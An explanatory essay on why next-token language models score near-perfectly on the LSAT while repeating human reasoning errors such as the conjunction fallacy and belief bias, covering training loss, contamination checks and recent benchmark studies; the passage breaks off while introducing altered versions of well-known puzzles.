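# Why next-word predictors pass exams such as the LSAT yet repeat human reasoning errors, and what this says about their training data

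## What is puzzling about a word predictor that passes the LSAT?

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT and similar systems run on such models. Developers first train a model only to predict how existing documents continue. Those documents contain textbook solutions and careful proofs, but also bad arguments, wrong guesses and popular misconceptions. By 2023, models trained this way were doing well on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which consists largely of questions about arguments and what follows from them. They were also repeating some of the best-known human reasoning errors.

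The philosopher Kevin Dorst set these two findings against each other in 2023. He had tried classic puzzles from the psychology of judgment on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that it committed the conjunction fallacy, among other errors. To commit this fallacy is to judge "A and B" more probable than "A" alone, which probability theory rules out. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from people and copies their errors. Dorst thought this too simple, because a model that only copied its data should reason about as well as the average internet user, and GPT-4 did far better than that on exams. His argument runs roughly as follows:

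1. A model that merely reproduced the mix of good and bad reasoning in its training text would reason about as well as the average person who wrote that text.
2. GPT-4 did much better than that on the LSAT and other exams.
3. So GPT-4 does not merely reproduce the mix. On exam questions, at least, something favors the correct examples over the incorrect ones.
4. The training text contains correct answers to conjunction problems too.
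5. GPT-4 commits the conjunction fallacy anyway.
6. So whatever favors correct examples on exam questions fails to do so on conjunction problems, and anyone who explains the exam scores this way owes an account of the difference.

Psychologists have long taken the conjunction fallacy as evidence that people do not reason with probabilities. Dorst also argued that this evidence weakens once a system built on probabilities makes the same error. His argument is about people, and the puzzle about models does not depend on it.

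Critics of premise 1 argue that a model predicts the particular writer the context suggests, who need not be average. Premise 5 needs qualifying because, as Dorst himself noted, GPT-4 recognized the best-known conjunction problem when the wording was close to the original but made a mistake when he altered the case.

### The two tests

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) runs the LSAT and a preparation site called LawHub. According to LawHub's *What's in the LSAT?*, test takers sit four multiple-choice sections of 35 minutes each. Two sections of Logical Reasoning and one of Reading Comprehension count toward the score, and LSAC uses the remaining section to try out new questions. A Logical Reasoning question gives a short passage, adapted from the kind of argument found in newspapers, advertisements or ordinary talk, and asks one thing about it: what it assumes, where it goes wrong,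 or how a further fact would affect it. Nobody needs to know the word "syllogism". Here is an invented example:

> In March the town library began lending laptops. In April it had a fifth more visitors than in March. The librarian concludes that the laptops brought in the extra visitors. Which one of the following, if true, most weakens the librarian's argument?
>
> A. Many residents of the town already own a laptop.
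> B. The town's only other library closed for repairs at the end of March.
> C. The librarian had hoped for an even larger increase.
> D. Borrowers must return a laptop within one week.
> E. The library bought its laptops second-hand.

The answer is B, because it supplies another cause for the rise. The librarian infers that one event caused the rise because the rise came after it, and the other four choices barely affect that inference. The directions in LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 1* require test takers to choose the best answer, since more than one choice could conceivably answer a question. LawHub's *How Is the LSAT Scored?* states that every question carries the same weight and that there is no penalty for wrong answers. LSAC converts the number of correct answers to a scale from 120 to 180 and reports the percentage of recent test takers who scored lower. Random guessing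 among five choices would get about a fifth of the questions right.

GPT-4's 2023 scores are from an older version of the LSAT, which included a section of "logic games", puzzles about ordering and grouping things under a set of rules. In August 2024, LSAC replaced that section with a second Logical Reasoning section (LSAC, *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*). The format will change again in August 2027, but LSAC says the question types will stay the same.

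The standard test of the conjunction fallacy is the Linda problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement?

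The description fits a feminist and does not fit a bank teller, so the second option sounds better. It cannot be more probable. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist),

and the last term is never below zero. If 20 of 1,000 women who match the description work as bank tellers, the feminists among those 20 cannot number 21.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates, and 85% chose the conjunction. Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case they made no error. To check, the two psychologists had 119 other students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives nobody a reason to read one statement as excluding the other. Even then, 82% rated the conjunction higher. They also showed 58 students a valid argument for the right answer next to an argument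 from resemblance (Linda is more like a feminist than like a teller), and 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. Training in statistics helped. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the fallacy on the rating scale. Some psychologists still hold that people give "probable" a reasonable conversational meaning in such problems, so calling the conjunction wrong is more open to dispute than calling choice A wrong in the library question.

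The figure for the graduate students matters for the puzzle about models because the share of correct answers to the Linda problem in a body of text will depend a good deal on who wrote the text.

### What the training objective rewards

A model does not read whole words or sentences as units. It reads tokens: a common word is usually one token, and a rarer word splits into several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, its weights, so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the quantity they try to make small is the loss:

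L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position t in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, based only on the tokens before it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much, token for token, as a true one.

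Now suppose that the same context turns up many times with different continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example of "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother", each at its own frequency. Let the context occur n times, let fₖ be the share of those occurrences in which continuation k follows, and let qₖ be the probability that the model gives to k. The context then contributes

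− n Σₖ fₖ log qₖ = n [H(f) + KL(f‖q)]

to the loss. H(f), the entropy of the frequencies, measures how varied the continuations are, and no change to the model can alter it. KL(f‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when qₖ = fₖ for every k. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the text, which is frequency matching.

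Suppose the Linda problem appears 100 times in the training text, followed by the right answer 15 times and the wrong one 85 times. If the model assigns probability q to the right answer, its loss over the 100 cases is −15 log q − 85 log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 15(1 − q) = 85q, so the loss is lowest at q = 0.15.

| Probability on the right answer | Loss over the 100 texts |
|---|---|
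| 1% | 69.9 |
| 15% | 42.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 |
| 99% | 391.6 |

The model that is nearly always right has by far the highest loss of the four. (An answer usually takes several tokens, but this changes nothing, since the probabilities of successive tokens multiply and their logarithms add.)

The 15 in this example is taken from the psychology experiment and is not a count of real documents. Students who tick a box leave no text on the web, while articles about the Linda problem tend to explain the right answer, so the true share of correct answers in web text may well be much higher. That would fit what Dorst saw when he used wording close to the original.

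The same arithmetic makes premise 1 of his argument precise. Suppose that the training text records people's answers to every question on an exam, and that a share rᵢ of the recorded answers to question i is correct. A model that gave each answer as often as it appears in the text would get Σᵢ rᵢ questions right on average. If every person answered every question, this is also their average score.

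Real models only approximate this ideal. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) also states that the best possible prediction is the true distribution of next words, but adds that no one can expect to reach it in practice, because data are finite, the network cannot express every function, and the training procedure is imperfect. Models may also depart from the true distribution in systematic ways. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analyzed transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in a setting where they predict a user's next click or purchase. They found that small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate differences in what the system recommends. Their analysis does not establish whether anything similar happens with right and wrong answers in text. The direct way to find out would be to count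 how often two continuations follow a phrase in the training text and compare that ratio with the model's probabilities.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights afterward. They may train the model to imitate good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training can reward correctness directly, which the pretraining loss never does. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly focus on post-training. Dorst tested the version of GPT-4 inside ChatGPT, which had already been through post-training, so his results cannot by themselves settle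 what next-token prediction alone produces.

### A question with no recorded answers

Frequency matching clearly predicts how a model will answer a puzzle that the training text repeats many times, but not how it will answer a question that LSAC wrote last month. No one has posted answers to the new question, so it has no frequencies to match and adds no term to the loss. As far as the formula goes, a model could put all its probability on choice A or spread it evenly over the five choices and have the same loss on the training text.

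Like a new LSAT question, most contexts longer than a sentence or two appear once or never in any collection of text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any collection of text. The Linda problem is an exception because it is famous, but even a version of it with a different name and job may be entirely new.

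A model still produces probabilities for a new context because the same weights process every text. The adjustments that helped it predict the training text also determine its predictions for new text, which is called generalization. The loss alone does not determine how a model will generalize, because many different settings of the weights can fit the training text equally well. Thrampoulidis works out which settings the standard training method, gradient descent, arrives at, but only for a simple linear model. The training objective also does not describe what happens inside the finished network. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the objective to evolution, which shaped the human brain through survival and reproduction, although a person doing arithmetic is thinking about neither.

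The simple picture therefore yields no prediction about LSAT scores, which is a more basic problem than predicting a low one. Success depends on what the model generalizes from the examples it did see, and those include both good and bad reasoning. The training text surely contains many passages in which someone spots the second cause that the librarian overlooked, and many in which someone reasons as the librarian did. It contains explanations of the conjunction rule, but also a great many descriptions of people in which the writer endorses the vivid, detailed guess. Dorst's question is then why the better examples would determine the answer to a new LSAT question, while the worse ones determine the answer to a reworded Linda problem.

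There are five main explanations, and more than one may be true. First, people who get a question wrong may usually give different wrong answers, which would make the correct answer the most common one except where many people share an error. Second, correct rules may be easier to learn than errors, because a correct rule helps predict far more texts than any one error does. Third, the model may infer from the context what kind of writer it is predicting and answer as that writer would. Fourth, developers may remove unreliable text from the training data and repeat reliable text, so that the model never sees the internet's unfiltered mix. Fifth, the decisive factor may be post-training, when developers reward correct answers.

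## How well do models do on the LSAT, and have they seen the questions before?

Frequency matching would easily explain a high LSAT score if the questions and their answers were in the training text. Dorst's puzzle arises only if models also do well on questions that were not in that text.

### From 149 to 180

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored 149 on the LSAT, at about the 40th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 163, at about the 88th. OpenAI used published exams and did not train the models specifically for them. It tested GPT-4 after post-training, but the base model did only slightly worse.

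Those scores are now out of date. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. The main test was the April 2025 LSAT, with 50 Logical Reasoning and 27 Reading Comprehension questions. Ku chose it because all eight models had stated training cutoffs before that month. For comparison, Ku added 1,037 questions from ten older tests, which any of the models might have seen. Ku gave the models each question separately, and the basic prompt simply asked for the answer.

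| Model | April 2025 test (77 questions) | Older tests (1,037 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2% | 63.2% |

The last two are small models, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, trained to imitate its written reasoning. They write in the same style but get far fewer answers right, though still many more than the one in five expected from guessing.

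In one of the April questions, a researcher disputes the claim that in 1690 Massachusetts became the first government other than China's to issue paper currency. The researcher points out that in 1685 the government of New France paid its soldiers in playing cards with an official value. Test takers must find the assumption that makes the researcher's conclusion follow, which is that the cards were made of paper. All six larger models chose this answer. The 7B model chose the statement that people in Massachusetts had no playing cards before 1690, which is irrelevant to the argument.

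Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions correctly under the basic prompt. It missed one question under a second prompt and three under a third. DeepSeek-R1 missed one under the basic prompt and none under the other two. If a model gets 97.2% of LSAT questions right, as Kimi did on the older tests, its chance of getting 77 in a row is 0.972⁷⁷, or about 11%. The six larger models took the April test under three prompts each, for 18 runs in total. The same calculation, using each model's accuracy on the older tests, predicts about three perfect runs, and there were three. So Kimi's perfect score is no reason to rank it above the others. More importantly, five models from five companies all get about 98% of LSAT questions right.

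A test-taker can miss questions on the LSAT and still get the top score of 180. Ku notes that GPT-5 did so with 76 correct answers. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also got 76, and in all, half of the eight models scored 180.

The rise from 163 to 180 somewhat overstates the improvement, because GPT-4's exam included logic games and later models' exams did not. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) tested models on logic games alone, and GPT-4 got only about a third of the questions right, so some of its lost points on the LSAT came from that section.

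The closest comparison for models newer than Ku's comes from law professors at the University of Maryland, who gave models their own final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that the older GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between B+ and D, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 received its first A+s in spring 2025. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that the professors tested GPT-5.5 a year later and gave it eight grades, ranging from A+ to B+. They concluded that it had not noticeably outperformed o3, but warned that so few exams could give a misleading result.

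Models still have more room to improve on legal tasks in general than on the LSAT. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which ranks models on publicly available legal reasoning tasks. It scored 88.56%, and the next two models were within 0.3 points.

### How to tell whether a model has seen a test

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. A developer can search the data for them, but outsiders usually can't access it and have to infer contamination from the model's answers.

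To check whether GPT-4 had seen exam questions before, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched for them in the model's training text. It found matches for 39 of the 100 multiple-choice questions on the LSAT. GPT-4 got 25 of those 39 right (64%) and 51 of the other 61 (84%), the opposite of what we would expect if it had been reciting answers. Removing the matching questions would have raised its score from 163 to 169, and OpenAI reported the lower score.

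This is fairly good evidence against recall, though the search could miss a question that someone had retyped with small changes. It also did not cover the answers, so a match does not show that GPT-4 had seen the correct one.

Outsiders can reword the questions and see whether accuracy drops. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the questions referred to things indirectly, the accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. In the same paper, a search for overlapping text found contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions, and a probe that asks models to guess a hidden part of a question flagged 72.5% on average.

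All three methods gave the same ranking of subject categories, which the paper takes as independent confirmation. But 13.8% and 72.5% cannot both be the share of questions the models had seen. A model may partly reconstruct a hidden piece of a question it has not seen because exam questions are predictable, and indirect wording may make a question harder for anyone. These methods are better at showing where contamination is likely than at measuring how much it raises a score.

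Newer models may be more likely to have seen test questions before. On a set of tax-law questions, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found signs of contamination of roughly 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for the older GPT-4.1. Gemini answered 94.85% of one type of question correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 85.66%. The nine-point difference may not be due to contamination, because Gemini 3 Pro is also a more capable model.

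Using questions newer than the training data avoids much of this problem. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) did this with the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 questions, which were too recent to be in its training data, and 0.396 on those from earlier years. The gap could be due to memorization or to difficulty, since some of the earlier exams were easier.

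### What Ku's comparison rules out

The five strongest models in Ku's study did about as well on the April 2025 LSAT as on older tests. They gave a combined 379 correct answers out of 385 on the April test, or 98.4%, and averaged 98.0% on the older ones. If they had relied heavily on remembering old questions, they should have done clearly worse on the new ones. Memory could still have added a point or two to the older scores without anyone noticing, because the April test has only 77 questions, each worth 1.3 points. But it could not account for most of a 98% score unless the April test was far easier than the older ones.

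Developers' stated training cutoffs do not fully establish that the April questions were new to the models, because the cutoffs may not cover everything used in post-training. The test's publication date is further evidence. Users of the test-preparation site 7Sage were discussing the April 2025 test as a new release in late October of that year (*New PTs released*, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, so the published test cannot have been in its original training data. Moonshot AI did not release Kimi K2 Thinking until November, so the case that the questions were new to Kimi depends more heavily on its stated cutoff of December 2024.

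Ku also shuffled the answer choices. A model that had memorized "C" as the answer to an old question would get it wrong when the right choice moved to another letter. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and GPT-5's went from 98.8% to 98.7% on the older tests. *Lost in the Logic* similarly compared accuracy with the right answer in its published position to the average over all five positions, and concluded that contamination had no strong effect. But shuffling detects only memorized letters. A model that remembered the wording of the right choice would still find it, so Ku's comparison between old and new tests is more informative.

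Ku concludes that the scores reflect "genuine reasoning rather than recall of memorized answers". This leaves out the effect of practice on similar questions. LSAC's *Disclosed and Nondisclosed LSATs* states that LSAC has released more than 75 complete tests. At about 100 questions each, that is more than 7,000 questions, many with published explanations of why each choice is right or wrong. LSAC never reuses a released test, but it writes new questions of the same types. A model that has read thousands of worked examples may have learned how LSAT arguments go wrong and what the right choice tends to look like, without having seen any question on the new test.

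The models' answers show signs of such practice. According to the published summary of its reasoning on the playing-card question, Gemini 2.5 Pro applied a "Negation Test", a technique from LSAT preparation courses in which one supposes that a choice is false and checks whether the argument collapses. Courses teach it for questions about what an argument *needs* to assume, but the playing-card question asks what would be *enough* to make the conclusion follow. Gemini used a technique meant for a different question type, as a student who had crammed for the exam might, and still got the right answer because here the same choice is both needed and enough.

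Ku also ran a small experiment, which suggests that explanations of old questions can help a model with new ones. Ku trained a copy of the 7B model to grade written reasoning, using 209 examples based on LSAC's explanations for two older tests. The original model then wrote five answers to each April question, and the copy picked the one whose reasoning it rated highest. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.6%, compared with 55.8% when taking the most common of the five answers. This was a pilot with one model and 77 questions.

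Practice isn't cheating, and human test takers do a lot of it, but it limits how widely one can generalize from the score. Ku's results are good evidence that models can answer new LSAT-style questions, but much weaker evidence about how they handle arguments that look nothing like an LSAT question.

### Are the remaining errors systematic?

Ku asked each model every question five times to see whether the remaining errors were random. The larger models usually gave the same answer all five times. GPT-5, for example, did so on 92.8% of the older questions. Ku reports that the larger models' few wrong answers also typically recurred in all five samples, and calls these errors deterministic.

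Ku's figures support this only in part. On the older tests, about 28 of GPT-5's first answers were wrong, and taking a majority vote over its five answers to each question corrected 18 of them. For the five strongest models together, voting corrected 68 of about 142 first-answer errors and turned 11 right answers into wrong ones. So for nearly half of the questions a model first got wrong, it usually answered correctly when asked again. The April test has too few errors to add much, though GPT-5 missed two questions on it and voting corrected neither.

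An error that appears only on some attempts may be a slip in a long chain of thought, while one that returns every time suggests that the model has learned something wrong, or perhaps that the question is ambiguous. The persistent errors are therefore the ones to compare with human errors. If a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer as most people who miss the question, it may well have picked up the same mistake.

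### Better than whom?

A percentile rank such as the 88th depends as much on the people in the comparison as on the model. The dispute over GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Examination, a licensing exam for lawyers in many US states, shows this. Daniel Katz and colleagues, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-4 a simulated version of the exam. It scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, at about the 10th.

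Martinez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, traced the 90th percentile to figures for people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, and they score lower than test takers in general. Against July test takers, the same 298 points put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile. Martinez estimated the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time and the 48th among those who passed, with only the 15th on the essays. GPT-4's answers were the same throughout, and only the comparison group changed. (Martinez also questioned the grading of the essays, which is a separate objection to the 298 itself.)

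GPT-4's LSAT score of 163 is higher than most test takers' scores but well below 174, which Ku gives as the median for applicants admitted to Harvard Law School. In his second premise, Dorst compares GPT-4 with the average person who wrote its training text, rather than with either of these groups. LSAC's percentiles cover only people who want to go to law school, most of whom have prepared for the test. The average internet user would probably score lower than they do, so GPT-4's percentile most likely understates its lead over the average writer of its training text.

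### From the exam to other reasoning

Law schools use the LSAT because it predicts first-year grades, and Ku cites research by LSAC that finds it the best single predictor of them. That correlation was found among people, whose skill at LSAT arguments tends to go along with other abilities, such as writing a clear essay or noticing that a client has left something out. The same abilities may not go together in a model, so researchers have to test each one, as the Maryland professors did with essays. o3 did well on those, but it got its lowest grade in administrative law because the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent, after the model's training data ended. The LSAT would not reveal that gap, because it requires no legal knowledge.

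The exam format also makes the reasoning easier, because each question asks something definite and the best answer is listed among the choices. Outside the exam, someone who hears that laptops brought more visitors to the library has to think of questioning the claim, and has no list of choices mentioning that another library has closed, which could also explain the increase. Test takers also know in advance that most of the arguments have a flaw. A prompt that begins by saying an LSAT question follows, as Ku's basic prompt did, in effect gives a model the same information.

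A high LSAT score is therefore strong evidence that a model can find the gap in an unfamiliar argument when the question asks for it. The Linda problem instead tests whether a model will apply a rule that nobody has mentioned when a wrong answer sounds more natural. GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT but failed Dorst's altered versions of the Linda problem.

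## Which human reasoning errors do models repeat?

GPT-4 failed Dorst's altered versions of the Linda problem, and it also chose the conjunction as more probable when it had no relevant evidence. In a related test, it rated a single statement more probable than "this statement or another one", which probability theory also rules out. Dorst's tests were small, and he asked readers to try variations.

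Dorst also tested GPT-4 for overconfidence, another error that psychologists have found in people. He asked it which of two American cities had more people and how sure it was. Its average confidence was 73.3%, but it got only 18 of 34 pairs right, or 52.9%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 35.2% to 70.5%, so the gap is only just significant. The questions were also unusually hard because Dorst chose cities of similar size, and almost anyone looks overconfident on unusually hard questions.

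The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after several tails in a row, heads is due. A fair coin switches between heads and tails half the time, but the sequences that people make up switch about 60% of the time. GPT-4 made up five sequences of 100 tosses, which switched 60.8% of the time. A fair coin would almost never switch that often in 500 tosses. GPT-4's switching rate also rose with the length of the streak, from 52% after a single result to 79% after three identical ones.

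Dorst also described to GPT-4 a series of draws from a bag that held either mostly red or mostly green marbles. The ten red and ten green draws cancel out, so GPT-4 should have finished 50% confident that the bag was mostly red. It finished 61.5% confident when the early draws favored red, and 35% when they favored green. People hold on to early impressions in the same way.

All of this comes from one model and a few prompts, so it cannot establish how common such errors are in models generally.

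### Human errors as a passing stage

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) found that GPT-3 made the same intuitive errors as people on two kinds of questions, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. The first kind came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The second kind were "semantic illusions", questions with a false detail that readers tend to overlook. An example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", since it was Noah, not Moses, who took them.

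The bat-and-ball problem is famous, so the newer models may have memorized the answer. Yax and colleagues therefore wrote new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test and the Linda problem. Their summary of the study, *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, describes three stages in OpenAI's models. The oldest gave no sensible answers, the intermediate ones made human-like errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. This order makes sense because a model has to understand a question fairly well before it can make the mistake people make. The intermediate models improved when the researchers asked them to think step by step or showed them one solved example.

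In the study by Yax and colleagues, GPT-4 consistently preferred the correct answer on new versions of the Linda problem, while Dorst's altered versions misled it. The results may differ because the problems were worded differently or because OpenAI kept changing the model. When Yax and colleagues retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, the results had changed, and not always for the better.

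Many wrong answers from this period did not resemble human errors. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each, for 840 responses. They recorded whether each wrong answer showed the bias the task was designed to reveal. By their figures, about 419 responses were wrong, and only 80 of those (19%) showed the human bias. GPT-4 gave 23 wrong answers, five of them human-like. Some models contradicted themselves. For example, Google's Bard worked out that it had to turn over two letters to check a postage rule, then gave only one as its answer. Models also answered the same question differently on different runs.

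The 19% depends on how one classifies the explanations. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. A small Llama 2 model answered that switching makes no difference, although its explanation had the contestant losing by keeping the door and winning by switching. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classify this error as unlike a human one because the explanation is incoherent, but people usually give the same answer.

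Comparing easy and hard versions of the same task avoids this difficulty. Psychologists have rewritten several of the tasks so that people find the right answer more easily. Of the three rewritten tasks in the study, only one, about the meaning of a positive HIV test, was generally easier for the models too, though not for the Llama 2 models. If models failed for the same reasons as people, the rewriting should have helped them on all three.

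False beliefs showed a different pattern from reasoning errors. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021), such as what happens to someone who breaks a mirror, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and her colleagues had dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowers its score. But the trend with size fits frequency matching well, because a model that is better at predicting human text is also better at predicting popular falsehoods.

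### Arguments with believable conclusions

Consider two short arguments:

> All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk.
>
> All birds lay eggs. Ducks lay eggs. Therefore, ducks are birds.

The whale argument is valid, since its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The duck argument is invalid, because other animals lay eggs too. People often get both wrong because they judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is one of several "content effects", in which the subject of an argument affects how well people judge its logic.

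*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found that models, like people, reasoned better about believable situations than about unrealistic or abstract ones. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later studies that extended the finding to other rules of logic.

Belief bias now varies enormously between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 of them on arguments like the two above and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. These are six of the results:

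| Model | Difference in points | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.9 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8 | 99.2% | 98.4% |

On the conflicting arguments, the smallest model in the table did worse than it would have by guessing. Size alone does not remove the bias, since the 70B Llama model has far more of it than GPT-OSS-20B, which is less than a third as large. A written chain of thought does not remove it either, as the Qwen model shows. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was told to reason step by step and still called an invalid argument about birds and cows "a classic example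 of a valid deductive argument". It apparently did so because the conclusion was obviously true, and the steps justified a verdict it would have given anyway.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that did well on the LSAT in Ku's study, has almost no belief bias. This is to be expected, because LSAT test-takers often have to find the flaw in an argument whose conclusion sounds reasonable.

### GPT-5's election forecasts

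The most detailed recent comparison with people uses political forecasts instead of the Linda problem, and it distinguishes single from double fallacies. Suppose someone gives Trump a 55% chance of winning Georgia and a 92% chance of winning Montana. If they give him a 60% chance of winning both, they commit a single conjunction fallacy, because they rate the combination as more probable than one of its parts. If they give him 95%, the fallacy is double, because they rate it as more probable than either part. The Linda error is normally single, because people rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" but below "feminist". A disjunction fallacy is the reverse error of rating "A or B" as less probable than at least one of its parts, and it is double when "A or B" is rated as less probable than each part.

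Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used data from an earlier study, co-authored by Pothos, in which Americans made forecasts shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave 78 estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how likely Biden or Trump was to win particular states and combinations of states. For each of 553 participants, the researchers ran a session in which GPT-5 took on that person's age, gender, education and home state. They gave GPT-5 the same instructions as the participants, including to go by first impressions and to answer as if the election result were unknown. To imitate human memory, they let it see only its seven most recent questions and answers.

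| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction estimates with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunction estimates with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

GPT-5 committed far fewer conjunction fallacies than people did, and almost no double conjunction fallacies, which appeared in about one in a thousand of its conjunction estimates. The probabilities it gave Biden and Trump of winning the same state nearly always added up to 100%.

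The design may partly explain why GPT-5 was so consistent about single states and less so about combinations. Each session opened with the six questions about single states, which all fit within GPT-5's seven-question memory. GPT-5 could therefore subtract its earlier figure for Trump from 100 to get Biden's. Once the session moved on to combinations, the single-state figures soon dropped out of that memory, and GPT-5 had to estimate without them. Imannezhad and colleagues did not test other memory lengths.

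Many of the single fallacies may also be small errors. On average, GPT-5 gave Trump about a 55% chance of winning Georgia and a 92% chance of winning Montana. If he won Georgia he would almost certainly win Montana too, so his chance of winning both is only slightly below 55%. An estimate of 56% for both would count as a single fallacy, while a double fallacy would require an estimate above 92%. People judged the same states under the same scoring rule, so this doesn't explain their much higher rates, but it does mean that the 18.8% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 makes large errors.

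Knowing how the election turned out doesn't explain GPT-5's low error rates. When Imannezhad and colleagues ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, the rates fell to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions.

They also found that GPT-5 sessions with more conjunction fallacies had more disjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.97, while in people the two were unrelated. They suggest that a single mechanism causes both fallacies in GPT-5, but acknowledge that the correlation may arise from the model's very low fallacy rates. The questions could also explain the correlation, because each session covered one of two sets of three states, and the choice of set strongly affected both rates.

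### Old answers to new questions

Models can confuse a new puzzle with a well-known one, a mistake people cannot make if they have never heard the well-known one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) takes 97 well-known puzzles and changes a few words in each to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same color.

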